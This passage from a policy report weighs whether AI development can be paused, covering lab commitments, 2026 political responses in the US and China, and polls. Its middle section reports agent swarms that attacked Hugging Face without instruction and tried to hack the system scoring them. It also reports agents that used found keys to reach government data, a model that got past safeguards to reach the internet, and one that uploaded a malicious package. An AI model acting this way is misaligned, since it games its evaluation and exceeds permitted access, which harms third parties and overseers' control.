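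The biggest difference between AI and previously banned technologies is its commercial value. Nobody could sell the intermediate steps towards a nuclear bomb to hundreds of millions of customers, whereas each more capable AI model can earn money for the company that builds it. Chinese foam makers broke the CFC ban even though legal substitutes existed, and the profit from a banned AI model could be far greater. But trade can also help enforce a ban. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, civilian nuclear programmes make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and leave the country with more to lose from sanctions. A country whose economy ran on imported chips would have a strong reason not to get caught breaking an AI ban, at least until it could make its own chips.

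If the pessimists are right, anyone who broke an AI ban could expect to lose by it, unlike the cheats in these earlier cases. Soviet leaders did not expect their anthrax stores to harm them, and foam makers did not expect to suffer more than anyone else from a thinner ozone layer. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its builders would have little reason to build one in secret. But its leaders would hear about the danger from their own scientists and generals, and some of the people who advised the Soviet government on biological weapons wanted to make them.

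## What companies, governments and the public have done and said since 2023

An open letter in March 2023 asked AI developers to pause, but no major lab announced a halt in response. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but this was because of its own schedule rather than the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter had called for if labs did not pause.

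Instead of pausing, companies made conditional promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves, though nobody could enforce this. One of them was Zhipu, the Chinese lab now called Z.ai, so at least one Chinese developer has accepted in principle that it might have to stop.

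### A promise to stop, withdrawn

In 2026, Anthropic weakened its policy on when to stop training a model. The old policy required it to stop once a model reached a certain level of capability, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with a more flexible set of responses. A board member explained that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

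A leading lab thus gave the objection to a partial pause as a reason for its own conduct. This supports the first premise, that some capable developer will not stop, but awkwardly, because the company that expected others to continue also made itself more likely to continue. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar worries and suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

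The change also makes Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies race until the last moment and then stop, look less likely to work. The plan depends on a company keeping its promise to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic is the lab that most people would have expected to keep such a promise, and it gave up its clearest one before anyone had built superintelligence.

### The employees' letter

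On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which AI itself carries out. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists senior signatories including Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

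They wanted a pause or slowdown to be possible later, in case the technology advanced faster than its developers could handle, but they did not ask for one yet. This was a much smaller request than the 2023 letter's, but it came from inside the companies that would have to stop, and it concerned how to verify a pause, which the letter had not explained.

### What happened at Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI's agents turned out to have attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running programs.) According to Amodei, a swarm of agents launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He said individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm also tried to hack into the system that was scoring its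 performance.

The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for the date or the sum. The incident is much firmer evidence than the forecast, because it shows that a leading lab can lose control of its agents without intending anything reckless.

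OpenAI halted development after the attack became public, and again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the second halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Some agents had found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Others had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that OpenAI also called the September halt because an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

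OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), or less than a week if the decision came when Condon says it did. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

These unilateral pauses by one of the world's most capable developers count against the claim that no company will ever stop alone. But OpenAI stopped because its own models had misbehaved, not to persuade anyone else, and neither Condon nor Lotz reports that a rival also stopped. A halt of a week or two to repair security is more like grounding an aircraft after a fault than like the pause Irving or Yudkowsky has in mind.

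Anthropic had trouble similar to OpenAI's when its Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers use (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei says every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

The objection relies on the term "responsible labs", which fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well after these incidents. Pausing their work would remove a real source of danger, so a partial pause is worth more than the objection implies. But the incidents do not show that the remaining developers are any safer. A Chinese lab with the same problem might disclose less about it, and even OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was incomplete.

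### Amodei's plan of 12 September

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause "made little sense". He had since changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had started to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). He now thought current models were good enough to teach researchers a great deal about alignment, so an extra year or two would be well spent.

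His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
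3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It is the least demanding step and does not itself slow anything down, but it would let outsiders confirm that a company was keeping a later promise to slow down. Starting there is sensible, because the models and war games described earlier suggest that restraint fails when nobody can see whether the others are cheating.

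### Nine hours of agreement

Three other lab heads responded the same day. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and in an interview released that day he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

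None of them named a date, a limit or a model that their company would not build. People who hope that restraint spreads can point to how fast the others followed Amodei, but agreeing with an essay doesn't oblige a company to slow down. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made this point more harshly when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know this was an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the biggest companies.

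The companies had other reasons to speak up that week. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress had found that voters liked talk of restricting AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If so, the threat of regulation partly produced the response that supporters of a lone pause expect a good example to produce.

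### The refusals

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. By 15 September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that neither serious legislation nor worldwide cooperation was likely before a major incident. Later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He complained that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China, and said it would stay ahead, as Condon reports.

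Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the case about China most often. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

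This appears to be the objection in its strongest form, because a government that ranks a Chinese lead above every other risk cannot pause while China continues. It differs from the pessimists' argument, though, because they fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, while Bessent worries only about China building it. Evidence that American labs cannot control their own agents would greatly worry a pessimist but need not change Bessent's position.

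Bessent also argued in June that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead. This has some logic as a bargaining position, but it gives the leading country a reason never to settle. By the same reasoning, any concession that shrinks the lead also removes China's motive to negotiate.

#### How it looked from China

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. The available Chinese reactions are mostly about American motives. The news site Guancha accused Bessent of talking wild nonsense in the headline of its report on his June speech. The report, *美财长大放厥词* (2026), also quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said in May that China and the United States, as major AI powers, should work together on both the development and the governance of AI. This was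 standard diplomatic language, and Guo said it a month before Bessent's remark, so it was not a reply to him.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier Anthropic initiative as part of a long effort to build a safety story that strengthens the company's market position. It also argues that such an arrangement would last only if both the United States and China took part. In the United States, Sacks came to suspect much the same motives.

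Bessent's speech was also badly timed. The day before, on 22 June, China had put ten American entities on an export control list and barred 46 American companies from government purchasing, in retaliation for the Pentagon's labelling of Chinese technology firms as military companies. A Chinese official who wanted to argue for restraint that summer would have seen the Americans as the developers refusing to stop, and would have had to explain why China should trust a government that was restricting its access to chips and describing its success as the worst thing AI could bring.

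So each government can cite the other's conduct as its reason to continue. This fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game described earlier, because two countries that would both prefer a joint slowdown would behave this way until one of them believed the other. The two cases cannot be distinguished from public statements. But Trump's and Bessent's remarks about the danger make it unlikely that the present American government sees a joint halt as the best outcome.

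### What was then done

Four days after Amodei's essay, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an alert system for AI incidents when they met at the White House later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In October, Bessent still criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

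By November he was describing a regular dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI in general. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

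These are small steps, but MIRI's researchers also suggested starting with hotlines. A channel for reporting accidents would also matter if a Chinese lab had an incident like the Hugging Face attack. At present, such an incident may be the event most likely to make Chinese leaders as worried as some American executives are.

The US government has secured voluntary commitments from the industry to part of Amodei's first step. On 29 September, three days after reports of Trump's remark about brakes, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had by then begun to host. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December,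 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This is the best example so far of one company's commitment spreading. Anthropic acted alone on 12 September, and within three months five other companies had promised something comparable. Amodei would call this the Race to the Top, while others might credit the Hugging Face attack, the elections or the White House. Nobody can separate these causes. Inspection, which requires a company to give up some secrecy and a little money, has spread much more than slower development, which loses it market share.

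### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had put off pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No incident had prompted this, Amodei said. The company moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring, Gangwar reports, fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. (CNN's report, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a release would do less to slow progress, because a lab can go on using an unreleased model for its own research.)

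Anthropic's six-week delay was about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. It was a larger part of the lead one American lab has over the next, which is rarely more than a few months, as Amodei points out in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So the delay was a real sacrifice, but it was far from the trial halt Irving proposed, because Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model and kept working on the rest.

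Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public, ABC News reports. One day's trading proves little, since other news about the company came out at the same time. But the rise counts against the assumption that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down, at least when the slowdown is this short.

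Amodei also said the law should require every frontier company to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The government would block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

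Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, as an experiment.

In September, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he needed to stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if AI takes six more generations of models to get beyond Anthropic's control, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, since it assumes no progress during the waits, when researchers could keep working with the previous model.

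Under the legal version, by contrast, six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, or about one to one and a half years, which is within the range that Amodei hoped a slowdown would provide. But that is longer than the American lead over China. If Chinese labs did not wait and kept their present speed, 60-day waits would use up a seven-month lead after three or four generations, and 90-day waits after two or three. By Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, the legal version would need either Chinese participation or export controls that widened the lead. He supports such controls, and Mowshowitz names three bills that Amodei has backed, two about chips and one that would get allies to match American restrictions.

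Häggström objects most to the gap between the 14 days Amodei accepts when acting alone and the 60 to 90 days he thinks are right but won't adopt unless his competitors have to. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do. This is the argument for stopping unilaterally, and it is hard to reject for someone who shares his view of the danger. Amodei does not share it, but his greater confidence doesn't explain why 14 days is the right length for a lab acting alone. A lab willing to lose six weeks on one model could presumably accept losing more than two on each.

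Later the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, but they do not say where the first threshold should be. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves only after developers have shown adequate safety could be quite strict. Its strictness would depend on who judged the evidence, and so far each company would be judging its own.

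### What binds anyone

Very little of this would stop a developer that changed its mind.

| Step | Who takes part | Does it slow development? | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | 1,134 employees | No | None |
| Endorsements of 12 September | Heads of four labs | No | Embarrassment |
| White House accord | Six American companies have agreed to the December deadline | No | The government's displeasure |
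| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Two governments | No | Distrust |
| Delayed pretraining | Anthropic | Yes, by at least six weeks | None, since Anthropic decides when it ends |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Slightly | None, since it is an experiment |
| State laws | Large developers | Hardly | Fines |

The state laws are the only binding rules in the table. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws make companies disclose more, but none sets the kind of speed limit Amodei wants. Lotz reports that Amodei would like any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that calls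 in Washington for new restrictions are growing.

No Chinese company is among the six that accepted the December deadline or the four whose heads endorsed a slower pace. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all make models within a year of the frontier. Z.ai's pledge in Seoul was voluntary, and an American accord would not bind any of the four. Nor would it bind a new American company that did not sign it. In this report's terms, nearly every frontier developer is still unregulated on speed, including those that say they want to slow down, because they could speed up without breaking any rule.

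The first premise has therefore held up well. Whenever someone has asked all developers to stop since 2023, at least some have carried on, and usually all have. There is more evidence than in 2023 that restraint spreads, but it comes only from easy tests. Nobody has yet seen how rivals respond when a leading lab stops for months and says it will resume only if they refuse to join.

### What the public and researchers want

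The public is much keener to slow AI development than governments are, though pollsters seldom ask whether people would support a pause that some developers ignored. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). YouGov polls from around the same time, which worded the question differently, found about 60% support.

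In two later polls, most American adults favoured caution over speed in AI development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in 2025. They found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, and 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for the majority view.

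A respondent could give any of these answers while assuming that everyone else would slow down too. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, came closer to the dilemma by mentioning the race. *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favoured caution by describing it as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. While 23% of voters wanted the United States to race ahead of China, half wanted it to use its lead to stop other countries from building a very powerful AI, which is closer to Yudkowsky's enforced ban than to a pause by America alone.

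None of these questions covered whether American companies should stop if Chinese ones carried on. Support would probably have been lower if they had. Meanwhile, state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. These restrictions apply only to American sites, so they slow the leading developers but not their competitors elsewhere.

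Researchers are more divided than the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. It also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-run future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

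That question was about global progress, so the slowdown it described would have covered every developer, and there was still no majority for slower progress. The researchers answered in late 2023, before AI agents had attacked anybody. The 1,134 employees who signed in July 2026 had seen more, but they chose to sign, so their number does not show what most of their colleagues think.
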